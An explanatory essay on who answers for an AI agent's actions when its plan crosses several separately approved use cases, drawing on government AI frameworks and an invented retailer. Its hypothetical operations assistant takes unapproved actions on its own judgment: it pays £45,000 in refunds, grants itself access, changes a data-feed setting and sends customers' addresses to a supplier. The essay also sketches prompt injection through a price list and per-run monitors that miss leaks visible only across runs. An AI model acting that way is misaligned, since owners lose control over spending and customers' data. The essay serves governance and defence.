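# Who owns an AI agent's actions when they span several approved use cases

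## How organisations approve and assign AI by use case

Organisations that govern their own use of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do it one use case at a time. A use case is a purpose for an AI system, described along with its users, data and tools, that an organisation reviews and approves as one item. The use-case owner is accountable for it after approval. A hospital might approve one use case for transcribing consultations and another for forecasting how many beds it will need, with a different owner for each, even if the same software does both jobs. AI agents complicate this arrangement because they choose their own steps and can combine tools, data and permissions from several approvals in a single task that no owner approved as a whole.

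An agent is software in which a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian Government, describes this loop and counts nothing as an agent without it. The loop lets the software try another route when the first one fails. The model takes in text and produces text, including plans and requests for action. Written instructions give it a role and limits, and a memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools are functions or services the agent can call to read or change something in another system, such as looking up an order or refunding a customer's card. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA),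 how much an agent can do depends on its action-space, meaning the tools it may call and its permissions on them, and its autonomy, meaning how far it may choose its own way to the goal.

### What counts as a use case

Governments have published some of the fullest descriptions of the practice. The present version of Australia's policy on AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds departments and agencies outside defence and intelligence. Many of its duties apply to the use case, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) page. The agency's *Appendix A* gives the reason that one AI system can have several applications, which can differ in purpose, function and risk. For example, a chatbot needs less scrutiny when it gives out opening hours than when it decides who receives a benefit.

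The United States uses a similar unit. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says 56 agencies reported 3,611 use cases for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of them, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total is an undercount because OMB lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively unless a particular one is high-impact. The twenty include generating code, booking travel accommodation and managing help-desk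 tickets, all of which an agent can now do.

Organisations have some choice in where one use case ends and the next begins. An Australian agency that uses Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, may treat it as a single complex use case and apply the safeguards that its riskiest use requires. It may also split Copilot into several use cases, each with its own owner and register entry. Two agencies can therefore both comply even if one has a single owner for Copilot and the other has several.

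Private organisations have less freedom than this suggests, because some laws also require a review of each stated purpose, and regulators are adding their own expectations. Singapore's financial regulator adopted AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions in October 2026, with the first requirements taking effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

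### From proposal to periodic review

Brackwater, an invented retailer, sells household goods in shops and online. Its customer service department wants an agent that reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and pays the refund.

The department starts with a proposal. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officials first describe the problem without mentioning AI, then the purpose of using AI, the alternatives that don't use it, the people it may affect and the benefits they expect. Brackwater's form might record that customers wait nine days for their money, that the agent is meant to pay simple refunds the same day, and that a fixed rule for anything under £20 would be a cheaper alternative. IAPP's *What is the perfect AI use case intake process*, the outline of a panel run by a privacy professionals' association,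 describes a trade-off in designing such forms. Asking for too much leads business teams to give confused answers or avoid the process, while asking for too little leaves reviewers without the context they need.

The proposal leads to a plain description of the use case and a decision on whether it needs a full assessment. Australian agencies must assess a use case if, among other criteria, the public will deal with the AI without human review or the AI will use personal data. Brackwater's agent would meet both criteria. Trivial uses can go through a shorter process. For example, one Australian agency's statement, hosted by ANU Cybernetics, gives standing approval to low-risk uses such as drafting emails with Copilot. For uses beyond these, staff must complete an impact assessment and register the use.

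Next, assessors turn the description into a risk rating. Those using the Australian tool judge the likelihood and severity of eight kinds of harm, including discrimination, privacy breaches and loss of public confidence. This gives the inherent risk, which is the level before new safeguards. A second rating, the residual risk, accounts for those safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors to rate the "intended scope and function" of the use case, so the rating applies only while the software stays within that description. American agencies instead decide whether or not a use is high-impact. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to all federal agencies, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Only high-impact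 uses must meet the memorandum's minimum safeguards.

For agents, IMDA adds factors that older forms tend to lack: whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether its actions can be undone, how freely it chooses its steps, and how complex the task is. The automation company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, applied this thinking to its own IT help desk by rating each type of ticket separately. A single rating for the whole desk would have hidden the differences in risk between tickets. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's sign-off, and the agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes.

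Security, legal and privacy staff then read the description and the rating, and set conditions. For hospitals, *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends a committee that screens proposals against the hospital's strategy and ethics, checks new tools for security and regulatory approval, and works with the privacy office on patient data. For high-impact uses, OMB also requires a review by someone inside the agency who took no part in the development, and whoever accepts the risk must see that reviewer's comments. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to record the subject of any legal advice but not its content, because writing the content down could waive legal privilege. At Brackwater, security staff might insist that refunds go only to the card that paid, privacy staff might limit the agent to twelve months of orders, and the lawyers might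 want a person to handle every refusal.

Approvers sign a particular document, and their signature has a limited scope. In Australia, the approving officer signs off the assessment and its risk ratings, but the Digital Transformation Agency warns agencies not to treat the assessment tool as authorising the proposed use. In the United States, one individual signs to accept the risk of a high-impact use case, but the information system that runs the AI still needs separate authorisation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* rules also require agencies to put the agreed safeguards in place before launch, and require a board or senior executive to govern any use case with a high inherent risk rating. Brackwater's operations director approves the refund agent with the three conditions above and a fourth, a ceiling of £200 per refund.

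The use case now goes into an inventory, or register. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* sets thirteen minimum fields, including a description, the owner's name and email address, both risk ratings and the date of the last assessment. The American form is longer and covers the problem, the outputs, the vendor and the use of personal information. It has a contact address but no field for an owner. Neither form has a field for the tools the software can call, or for other use cases that share its data. *AGL-1* (2026), a practitioner paper on company AI governance, sets a broader minimum: an inventory with a named business owner and a named technical owner, plus risk tiers for AI systems, agents, data sources and tool actions.

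Organisations review the entry periodically to keep it accurate. They consider monitoring results and any changes since approval, then confirm, amend or retire the use case. Australian agencies must re-check an assessment whenever the use case changes materially in scope, usage or operation, and must review high-risk use cases at least every twelve months. OMB asks for monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in context. Both rules depend on someone noticing the change. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies' contracts require vendors to announce new versions of their models, but there is no such notice when staff gradually begin to use the software for something else.

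### What an owner is expected to do

An owner's duties vary considerably between organisations. In Australian agencies, the accountable use-case owner registers the use case, ensures the impact assessment is done, monitors the results, repeats the assessment when necessary and keeps records that an auditor could follow. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies consider splitting accountability, for example between a business manager and a technology manager.

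Organisations often give other duties associated with ownership to different people. In IMDA's illustration of roles, senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data an agent may reach, while product teams build, test and monitor it. Someone else may have the power to stop it. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording who can switch a system off in normal operation and who can halt it in an emergency, and advises spreading such roles among several officers where feasible. Funding deserves more attention than it gets, because an owner who cannot pay for monitoring will probably do little of it. OMB wants costs and expected savings in each high-impact assessment, but the Australian standard does not give the owner a budget.

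Responsibility for preventing harm is often shared. In another statement hosted by ANU Cybernetics, one Australian agency makes a use case's executive sponsor and the owner of the underlying IT system jointly responsible for monitoring, identifying negative impacts and taking measures against harm. The system owner here is the team responsible for a system the AI agent reads or changes. A department in the same collection names an executive sponsor and a business owner for every entry in its register, and makes the business owner responsible for the risk assessment.

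Different parties can do the work, answer for it and be legally liable for it. At Brackwater, an engineer maintains the refund tool, but the head of customer service answers to the directors for what the agent pays out, regardless of who wrote the code. If a customer is not paid money they are legally owed, their claim is against the company. Many organisations record who does the work and who answers for it in a RACI chart, a table that marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Legal liability is determined separately. OMB's memorandum, for instance, governs only how agencies use AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public, so an official's signature on a risk acceptance does not by itself give an injured citizen a claim. Individuals can still have legal duties from other sources. Australian officials owe a statutory duty of care and diligence,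 and the Digital Transformation Agency gives failing to validate AI outputs as an example of where that duty matters.

BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a study of ten countries, found that even for conventional AI, many government organisations were still unsure who owned the decision, although many governments had named who was accountable and set risk tiers. As a consultancy, BCG has an interest in finding problems that need advice, but the finding fits the rules above, which divide an owner's duties among several roles.

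### A working case: PwC Singapore

The arrangement can work for agents too. One IMDA case study describes an application that PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, built to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. An employee chooses the sections, and three agents retrieve and combine source material to produce a draft in seconds, using standard templates that PwC keeps up to date. The agents mostly work in a fixed sequence, but they return to earlier steps when a draft needs more material or a different structure.

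PwC divides human responsibilities among four parties. The use-case owner confirms that the application meets a legitimate business need and suits its purpose, and remains accountable for its responsible use and adequate human oversight. The Technology Risk Management Team helps assess risk, security and compliance, and advises on controls over models, tools, access rights and connected data. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, writes the prompts, chooses the model, configures the tools and monitors the model for changes. End users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

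Each of these people can do their part because of what they know before the software runs. The owner can judge whether the application is appropriate because it has a fixed purpose, which is to draft sections of internal reports. The risk team can advise on access because it knows which data sources and tools the agents will use. The AI Factory can test the steps because they come in roughly the same order every time. The end user receives a draft and can take as long as needed to read it. Bank of Singapore sets similar conditions for agents that draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. These agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they perform narrow tasks such as extracting figures. They make no decisions, and staff validate and approve the result.

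PwC's example is good evidence, within limits, that a firm can find a workable way to divide responsibility for an agent system. The account is the firm's own, and it includes no error rates and no incident that would show whether the division works when something goes wrong. The product is also a first draft, so a human reader can catch mistakes before they do damage, whereas an agent that pays money or changes an account can do damage before anyone reviews its work. IMDA itself cautions that autonomy may complicate ways of assigning responsibility that rely on static workflows.

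Another assumption behind the forms is that each task belongs to one use case. It doesn't appear on them because, for most software, it hardly needs stating. Someone who wants a report section uses the report-drafting application, and its owner is the right person to ask about the result.

### Three approvals at one retailer

After the refund agent, Brackwater approves two more. The purchasing department gets one that reorders stock from suppliers, and the IT department gets one that helps staff with passwords and access. The same in-house team builds all three on the same language model, but each has its own form, review and entry in the register.

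| Use case | Owner | Tools | Limit per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Head of customer service | Read an order; read a customer's account; pay a refund to the original card; email the customer | £200 per refund |
| Supplier purchasing | Head of purchasing | Read stock levels; read supplier prices; place a purchase order; email a supplier | £5,000 per order |
| Staff IT help | IT service manager | Read a help ticket; search the IT manual; reset a password; grant temporary access to an internal application | One staff account per action; eight hours per grant of access |

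When a request exceeds a limit, the agent passes it to the owner's staff. The systems behind the tools have separate owners. The finance systems team is responsible for payments, the supply systems team for stock and orders, and the security team for staff accounts. These teams approved each connection based on the form they were given, and none of the three forms mentions the other two use cases.

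This works well in ordinary cases. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer £150 for a lamp they never sent back. The payment record shows which agent paid, the register shows that the agent belongs to customer refunds, and the head of customer service explains the loss to the directors and decides whether to lower the limit.

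## How one agent's plan goes beyond the approved use cases

Some jobs need tools from more than one of Brackwater's three approvals. Suppose the in-house team builds an operations assistant, a single agent that takes managers' instructions in ordinary words and can call all twelve tools in the table above. The team submits no new form, because reviewers have already approved every tool and each tool keeps the limit its owner agreed to.

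### One request, step by step

The deliveries manager asks the assistant to stop the complaints about late deliveries. The manager doesn't specify a tool, product or budget, so the model has to work out what the job involves.

The assistant reads recent orders and finds 360 customers waiting for the same £150 coffee machine, some for five weeks. It then reads the stock level and finds that Brackwater's warehouse has none, though the website is still selling them. The assistant's memory includes a note, from an IT help ticket it closed two months earlier, that the data feed sending warehouse figures to the website counts faulty returns as stock.

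The usual supplier needs six weeks to send more. Another company has sent Brackwater a price list, but Brackwater has never ordered from it. That company has 60 machines ready to ship. The assistant orders all 60 for £4,800 and asks the new supplier to post them straight to the 60 customers who have waited longest, which means emailing it their names and addresses.

To stop the error from recurring, the assistant uses the IT help tool to give the deliveries manager's account eight hours of access to the application that runs the data feed. That application has functions of its own, including one that edits the feed's settings. The assistant uses that function to remove returned goods from the count. Then it refunds the other 300 customers and emails each an apology.

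| Action | Approval behind the tool | Limit | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Customer refunds | Past twelve months | Past five weeks |
| Buy from a new supplier | Supplier purchasing | £5,000 per order | £4,800 |
| Grant access to the data-feed application | Staff IT help | One account, eight hours | One account, eight hours |
| Pay refunds | Customer refunds | £200 per refund | £150 per refund |

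Every action stays within its limit, so none of the three owners hears about the plan while it runs. But 300 refunds of £150 come to £45,000, a total nobody approved. The head of customer service agreed to refunds of up to £200 for customers who complain and are due their money back, but many of these 300 customers wanted a coffee machine.

The other steps have similar gaps. The purchasing form limits the size of an order but not the choice of supplier. No form covers the feed's settings, and the one the assistant changed applies to every product, so returned goods that are fit to resell now disappear from the website too. The plan may still be good, and the directors might have agreed to all of it, but they never had the chance to compare it with a cheaper option, such as an apology and a new delivery date.

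Brackwater is ahead of most companies in building such an assistant. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in 2026, they had yet to see organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions. However, the same report describes two existing products, a ServiceNow agent that coordinates specialised agents across departments and Microsoft's Scout, which works across a company's chat, email, calendar and contacts. Agents can also take unapproved steps with far fewer tools. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes.

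### What makes such plans possible

In conventional software, a programmer writes the order of the steps in advance, and a reviewer can read it. An agent's model picks each tool after receiving the result of the last one. The assistant checked the data feed only because the stock figures disagreed, and another run of the same request might have stopped at the refunds. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents may chain tools together in unanticipated sequences and turn minor errors into major ones.

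Shared connection standards widen the choice of tools. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how agents communicate with tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) standardizes how agents communicate with each other. Developers no longer need to build a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool. That saves a lot of work, but it also removes a project that might have prompted someone to ask for a review. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources.

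The set of tools may also grow while the agent works. Reid and colleagues list this as a separate risk factor, because an agent that reaches new channels or tools at run time can do more than its governance covered at design time. Brackwater's data-feed application is a small example, since its functions became available only after the assistant had granted the access. Public tool directories are a larger example. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. For some agents, a tool list shows very little of what they can do. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, and IMDA points out that it can take any action a person could take with a computer and browser.

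Memory carries information from one task to another. The note about faulty returns came from an IT ticket, which the IT form allowed the agent to read to help a member of staff, and the agent later used it to guide a purchase. That was useful here, but it might not be with personal data, and models are poor at keeping information from different tasks apart. Reid and colleagues cite research by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising multi-party meetings leaked private information roughly 40 per cent of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions.

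Errors spread the same way. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Stored files can make an invented detail harder to correct. In AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent made up a list of 93 contacts, and a second agent, asked to find it, created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

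Brackwater could also have built the assistant out of several agents, each with a few tools. IMDA describes three simple designs:

- In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. An order agent might pass its findings to a stock agent, which passes them to a purchasing agent.
- Under a supervisor, one agent breaks up the job and calls specialised agents as if they were tools.
- In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand over to one another when needed.

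Splitting the work among several agents lets the team set each agent's tools and permissions separately, but it does little to prevent the £45,000 in refunds. A refund agent under a supervisor would receive 300 instructions to pay £150, each within the agent's limit. The designs differ more in whether anyone can read the plan. A fixed sequence can be read before it runs, whereas a supervisor writes its plan during the task. In a swarm, there may be no complete plan to read, because each agent holds only its own part.

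A company also can't count on later agents to correct an earlier agent's mistakes. In a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. Disagreement between agents would sometimes help by accident. IMDA gives a hypothetical example of failure in which a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue agent blocks refunds above a threshold. At Brackwater, that kind of block could have saved most of the money.

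### Why approvals do not add up

A simple count gives a rough idea of how much the three reviews left out. Take k use cases with m tools each, and suppose that no tool belongs to two of them. An agent with access to everything has km tools, so it can make (km)^L different sequences of L calls. Only m^L of those stay inside any particular use case, which gives k × m^L sequences that stay inside one. The share is therefore

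k × m^L ÷ (km)^L = k^(1−L)

Brackwater has three approved use cases with four tools each. An agent making three calls can follow 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible sequences, of which 3 × 64 = 192, or 11 per cent, stay inside one use case. With five calls, the share falls to 1 in 81. The share shrinks as tasks get longer and as more use cases are approved, but the number of tools per use case cancels out of the calculation.

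The count includes every possible sequence, however unlikely or harmless. Reading an order, a stock level and a help ticket falls outside any single use case, although it changes nothing, while three password resets in a row fall inside one. An agent also doesn't pick tools at random, and real use cases often have some tools in common, which raises the share of sequences that fall inside a single use case. Still, even a perfect review of each form would leave 1,536 of the 1,728 sequences unreviewed.

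Checking pairs of tools is more practical. Twelve tools make 66 pairs, with 18 inside a single use case and 48 spanning two. One person could review those 48 in about a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar question in its review checklist: is there any pair of individually permitted tools that together would disclose more than the task requires, and does anything limit that combination? It concludes that most deployments cannot currently answer this satisfactorily.

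Three things can go wrong when an agent's plan crosses approved use cases, and they need different remedies. The simplest is that nobody limits what the agent's actions add up to. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that shared details from a person's calendar. Each call was permissible by itself, but the person had agreed to only a limited amount of disclosure overall. With no extra check, the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A check that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose reduced this only to 20. A check that kept a running total reduced it to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs used for comparison. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

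Brackwater could easily copy the running total. A ceiling of £5,000 a day on all refunds would have stopped the assistant after 33 of them. That would have prevented most of the loss in this example, and any company that lets an agent pay out money should probably have such a ceiling. But someone has to think of each total beforehand, and a total that crosses departments has no obvious owner. The whole plan cost £49,800, split between the head of purchasing and the head of customer service, and neither could have set a limit on the combined amount.

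Other problems arise only when abilities are combined. Brackwater's refund agent can read customers' accounts but can email only the customer. Its purchasing agent can email suppliers but cannot see customers' accounts. Neither can send customers' addresses to an outside company. The assistant has both agents' abilities, and it did send customers' addresses to one.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each pass a safety check and still be unsafe as a pair. It uses a model in which some abilities require several others at once. Suppose a forbidden result requires both the ability to read accounts and the ability to email suppliers. Neither ability alone makes anything new reachable, but together they make the forbidden result reachable. Checking the agents separately cannot reveal this, however much those checks improve.

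The proof is short, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about the phenomenon for decades. Its relevance depends on how often tasks have this structure. Of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several others jointly. That figure counts such steps whether or not they are dangerous, so it would include booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa. Spera also offers a fast method, with a provisional patent pending, for working out everything an agent can reach from a given set of abilities. It would be useful to a reviewer if someone had first written down which abilities combine to produce which others. That is feasible for twelve tools, but not for an agent that finds tools in a public directory.

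Practical systems face the same requirement. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a way to control agents with written rules, reports that checking single tool calls was the easy part. When the developers removed the rules that connected where data came from with where it went, the checks on single calls still worked but the checks on combinations failed. The computing time was negligible, and most of the work was in writing the rules and their exceptions. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In its tests, harmless-looking fragments held by different agents could add up to a prohibited use. Reviewing the fragments together blocked all 480 prohibited uses, while the agents still received 459 of the 480 items they needed for authorised ones.

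The hardest problem is with rules about how an agent treats similar cases, because no single task can break them. Pandey and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but may not let the reasons the user is busy affect what it offers. Suppose it offers ten o'clock when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and eleven when that appointment is a confidential interview. The user is free at both times, and either message is fine on its own. The confidential reason changed the offer, but a reviewer can see this only by comparing the two runs.

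The exact rule is that two runs with the same request and the same permitted information must disclose the same things. A single run always satisfies it, since there is nothing to compare it with. So a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must pass every run and will catch no violations. Using a better model in the monitor doesn't change this. When nine language models judged the steps one by one, eight approved the offending runs in all 30 trials. When the same nine models were shown both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time. None of the six existing safeguards in the survey compares runs.

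Brackwater could have this problem without any obvious sign. If the assistant immediately refunded customers with a history of complaints and made the rest wait, every refund would look correct, and someone would have to compare customers with similar orders to notice the difference. Pandey and colleagues looked for the scheduling leak in 80 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none. That result is reassuring, but it covers only one model on one task, so a company that changes models would have to test again.

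### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Security researchers have identified one dangerous combination of capabilities precisely enough to check for it. Willison calls it the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might have written, and a way to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions, but they cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from those in a web page or an email. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who can get text in front of the agent may be able to make it collect private data and send it out.

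At Brackwater, the new supplier's price list might contain a hidden instruction to send the customer contact list with any order. The purchasing agent would read that instruction but has no customer data to send. The refund agent has the data but never reads price lists, and it can write only to the customer concerned. The assistant reads the price list, has the data and can email the supplier. Each department's security review could have been competent and still missed this risk.

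A single tool can have all three properties. Willison mentions a GitHub connection that could read public messages from strangers, read private code and publish changes. Willison also distrusts products that promise to filter out such attacks, because catching 95 per cent of them is a poor result when the attacker can keep trying, and advises anyone who assembles their own set of tools to avoid the combination altogether.

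Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's examples, each agent gives up one property. A travel assistant reads the open web and holds the user's details, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so it runs in an isolated browser without private data. An internal coding agent can change live systems, so filters keep out text from untrusted authors.

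Meta applies the rule to a session, meaning everything the model has in view during one stretch of work, regardless of which approval each tool came from. That suits agents better than reviewing each use case separately. The rule is also strict, since Brackwater's refund agent has all three properties even before it is connected to anything else: it reads complaints from the public, sees customers' accounts and pays out money. Meta would want a person to approve its refunds, which would undo much of the benefit of paying them the same day. Meta concedes that the rule will not fit some sought-after uses, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also covers attacks but not an agent's own mistakes. No attacker was involved in the £45,000, and a hurried manager asked to confirm 300 reasonable refunds might well have confirmed them all.

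### Assessing work that nobody can list

Under the reassessment rules described earlier, the team probably should have treated the assistant as a fourth use case, with its own form, owner and review. But the form has to state a purpose, and this assistant's purpose is to help managers with whatever they ask.

In their August 2026 Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues argue that conventional risk assessment cannot handle an agent with a broad remit. Organisations are supposed to assess each new activity before deployment and set out its full scope. They cannot do this for such an agent, because its possible activities depend on what people ask and what it finds, and the same request can lead to different behaviour on different days. Assessors who cannot describe or guarantee the behaviour decline to sign off, so many of these systems never get beyond experiments, according to the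 report.

The strongest part of this argument concerns the inputs to each call, such as which supplier, which customers and what the email says. A reviewer can list the tool "email a supplier" but not every possible email. Tools that appear at run time also make the list incomplete. The number of sequences is a weaker objection, since Brackwater's 1,728 three-step sequences would fit in a spreadsheet and even the 62 billion ten-step ones form a finite list. But companies approve plenty of things without listing them. When Brackwater hires a buyer, it sets a spending limit and a job description and does not try to predict every purchase. An assessor could treat an agent similarly by limiting the worst it can do. That works reasonably well for money, less well for misuse of personal data, and hardly at all for the unequal treatment described above.

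The claim that many systems stall is also hard to judge, because Reid and colleagues drew on conversations with industry and give no figure. Some of those projects may have stalled for other reasons, such as cost or unreliable results, and in some cases refusing to sign will have been correct.

The report suggests two ways in which assessment might change. An organisation could approve an agent's plans as they arise instead of approving the agent. Or it could treat the agent like an apprentice, starting with small tasks and widening its remit as evidence builds up. But the report points out that software, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held to account for a mistake. A good record on refunds is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle suppliers, and a new version of the model may not behave like the one that built that record.

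### Narrowing the agent until it fits

Reid and colleagues say that organisations usually restrict the agent enough for an ordinary assessment to cover it instead. PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents, for example, use fixed templates and follow a mostly fixed order of steps. IMDA recommends designing agents around the boundaries between functions, for instance by keeping IT help apart from HR enquiries, and giving them set procedures to follow. It also prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces to limits written in the agent's instructions. If the software blocks the assistant's access to the refund tool, the assistant cannot issue a refund, however the model interprets the request.

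The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further, advising that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker gets in through a minor tool, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Narrower access would have limited the damage. But a strict reading of the low-risk advice would rule out Brackwater's refund agent as well as its assistant, and many agents that companies already run.

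Much business software now comes with agents built in. According to a case study from IMDA, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, by default confines these agents to the vendor's own platform and does not let them act freely across MSD's data and systems. The reasoning is that a vendor has presumably tested its agent inside its own product, but nobody may have thoroughly tested what happens when the agent acts in another company's product, and the standards for connecting the two are still immature. MSD's own agents go through reviews that become more demanding as their autonomy increases. MSD is also building software that enforces policy while the most autonomous agents run, and it will not enable those levels of autonomy until the software is in place.

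This is a sensible default that staff can understand and software can enforce. If Brackwater had bought its order, purchasing and IT systems from three vendors and applied the same rule, the assistant's plan would have ended at the first step. The agent in the order system would have found 360 late orders but had no way to spend £4,800, change the data feed or send addresses to a supplier.

An agent confined to one platform would also have failed to find the cause. The error lay between the warehouse and the website, so an agent that saw only one side would have noticed late orders or an odd stock figure, but not the connection. Staff would have had to work that out themselves, as they do now, and until they did, customers would have kept buying machines that did not exist. Confinement also does not limit what an agent does within its own platform, so the agent in the order system could still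 have paid all 300 refunds, which are made there.

A vendor's platform is also an awkward substitute for a use case. An agent confined to one large supplier's products can still cross several approvals, because that supplier may provide a company's email, documents, finance and customer records. Two small products from different vendors cannot exchange anything without an exception, even if both belong to the same approved use case. The rule therefore restricts companies with many vendors more than companies with one, regardless of how risky their agents are. MSD says it keeps the productivity benefits of approved uses, but the case study has no figures on how many useful connections the rule prevents or how often staff obtain exceptions.

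Confined agents can still affect one another through the records they share. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different people in an organisation already interact through documents, calendars and code, though no one has connected them. For example, Brackwater's refund agent might mark 300 orders as cancelled, and its purchasing agent might later use the order totals to decide how many coffee machines to buy. The refunds would then change the purchase, even though both agents had stayed on their own platforms.

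## Whose authority each action carries

When Brackwater's operations assistant requests a refund, the payment system checks the assistant's credential, the key, token or account it accepts as proof that a caller may act. It does not check which use case the refund belongs to or the reason for it. The credential therefore determines both what the agent can do and whose name appears in the log. That name may not belong to the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the example of the late coffee machines, the principal is the deliveries manager.

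### Three ways into a system

An agent can sign in as itself, use permissions a person has delegated to it, or use an account it shares with other software.

The security team can give the operations assistant its own identity by creating an account for it, with its own key and permissions. If the assistant then pays a customer £150, the payment log records the assistant as the payer. Anyone checking the payment can use Brackwater's records to find who answers for the assistant, but they can't trace the payment to the deliveries manager who requested it unless another log holds the request and someone matches the two. This arrangement suits work that no particular person asked for, such as a nightly stock check.

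Delegated permissions usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. Once the person agrees, a server issues a token, which the application presents with each request. What the log shows depends on what the server puts in the token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online. It warns that systems often log an agent's calls exactly as if the user had made them, which is called impersonation. At Brackwater, the deliveries manager would appear to have personally paid 300 refunds. Under true delegation, the token identifies both the person who gave the authority, in a "sub" (subject) field, and the agent using it, in an "act" (actor) field.

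A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Brackwater's accounting program, its refund agent and the assistant might all use the same one to sign in to the payment system. The log would then show only that account, which is maintained by the finance systems team, who did not decide to pay anyone. To find out which program paid a refund, somebody would have to compare the time of the payment with each program's own records. Companies keep shared accounts because they let a new project start without a new registration.

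| Way in | What the payment log shows | Who it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | The operations assistant | Whoever answers for the assistant |
| Delegated, with impersonation | The deliveries manager | The manager, as if no agent were involved |
| Delegated, with both identities | The manager and the assistant | The manager who asked, and whoever answers for the assistant |
| Shared service account | The account's name | The finance systems team |

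An agent that operates a screen and mouse creates the impersonation problem even when the company has set up its tokens properly, because it works through the user's own session. South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent and the user apart.

One task can also mix these methods. The assistant might read stock levels as itself, place an order with the manager's permissions and pay refunds through the shared account. IMDA therefore recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, such as independently or for a named user.

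### Intersection and union

The intended rule is that an agent may do something only if its principal may do it, the agent itself may do it, and the task calls for it. In the notation of sets, this is an intersection:

effective authority = principal ∩ agent ∩ task

IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. Some products already apply this rule. According to the security company Red Canary, an agent acting for a user in Microsoft's identity system gets only the intersection of the permissions involved.

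Suppose the deliveries manager is personally allowed to use five of the assistant's twelve tools: those that read orders, read customer accounts, read stock levels, email customers and search the IT manual. The table applies the rule to some actions that might help with late deliveries.

| Action | Manager may | Assistant may | Task allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
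| Read stock levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a customer's account | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Pay a refund | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Place a purchase order | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Change the delivery timetable | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |

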